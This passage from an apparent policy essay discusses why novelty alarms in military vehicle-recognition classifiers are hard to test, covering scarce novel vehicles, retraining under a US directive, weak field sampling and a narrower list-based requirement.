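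Testing on a vehicle also makes it hard to keep using that vehicle as a novel target. To count as novel, a vehicle must be absent from the training data, but once engineers have images of it, they have good reason to train on them. They could hold the vehicle out, test the alarm, and then retrain the classifier with the vehicle included, but they would then field a different version from the one they tested. Training on the extra vehicle might improve the features and make the alarm better, or it might make some other unknown vehicle look familiar.

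The same problem recurs with software updates. The US directive requires both algorithms that engineers can quickly reprogram and checks that later changes have not degraded critical safety features. If a novelty alarm counted as such a feature, every retraining would require a new test, and fewer novel vehicles would be left to test on. Testers who reused old cases would gradually learn how to pass them.

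Data from the field cannot easily make up the shortage. In the earlier example of 10,000 inputs, the detector missed 10 novel vehicles among the 9,462 inputs it did not flag. Crews who check only the flagged inputs would never find those ten. If analysts checked a random 300 of the unflagged inputs, they would have a 73% chance of finding no missed vehicles, and could wrongly conclude that the detector misses almost no novel vehicles.

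A narrower requirement would be easier to test. A government could publish a list of civilian vehicles common in a region, specify the angles and sensors, and require the alarm to flag a stated share of images of each vehicle while accepting a stated share of known targets. Testers could check this with ordinary statistics, and a failure would be easy to interpret. The requirement would protect drivers of the listed vehicles if conditions in use matched the test, but it would guarantee nothing for unlisted vehicles.
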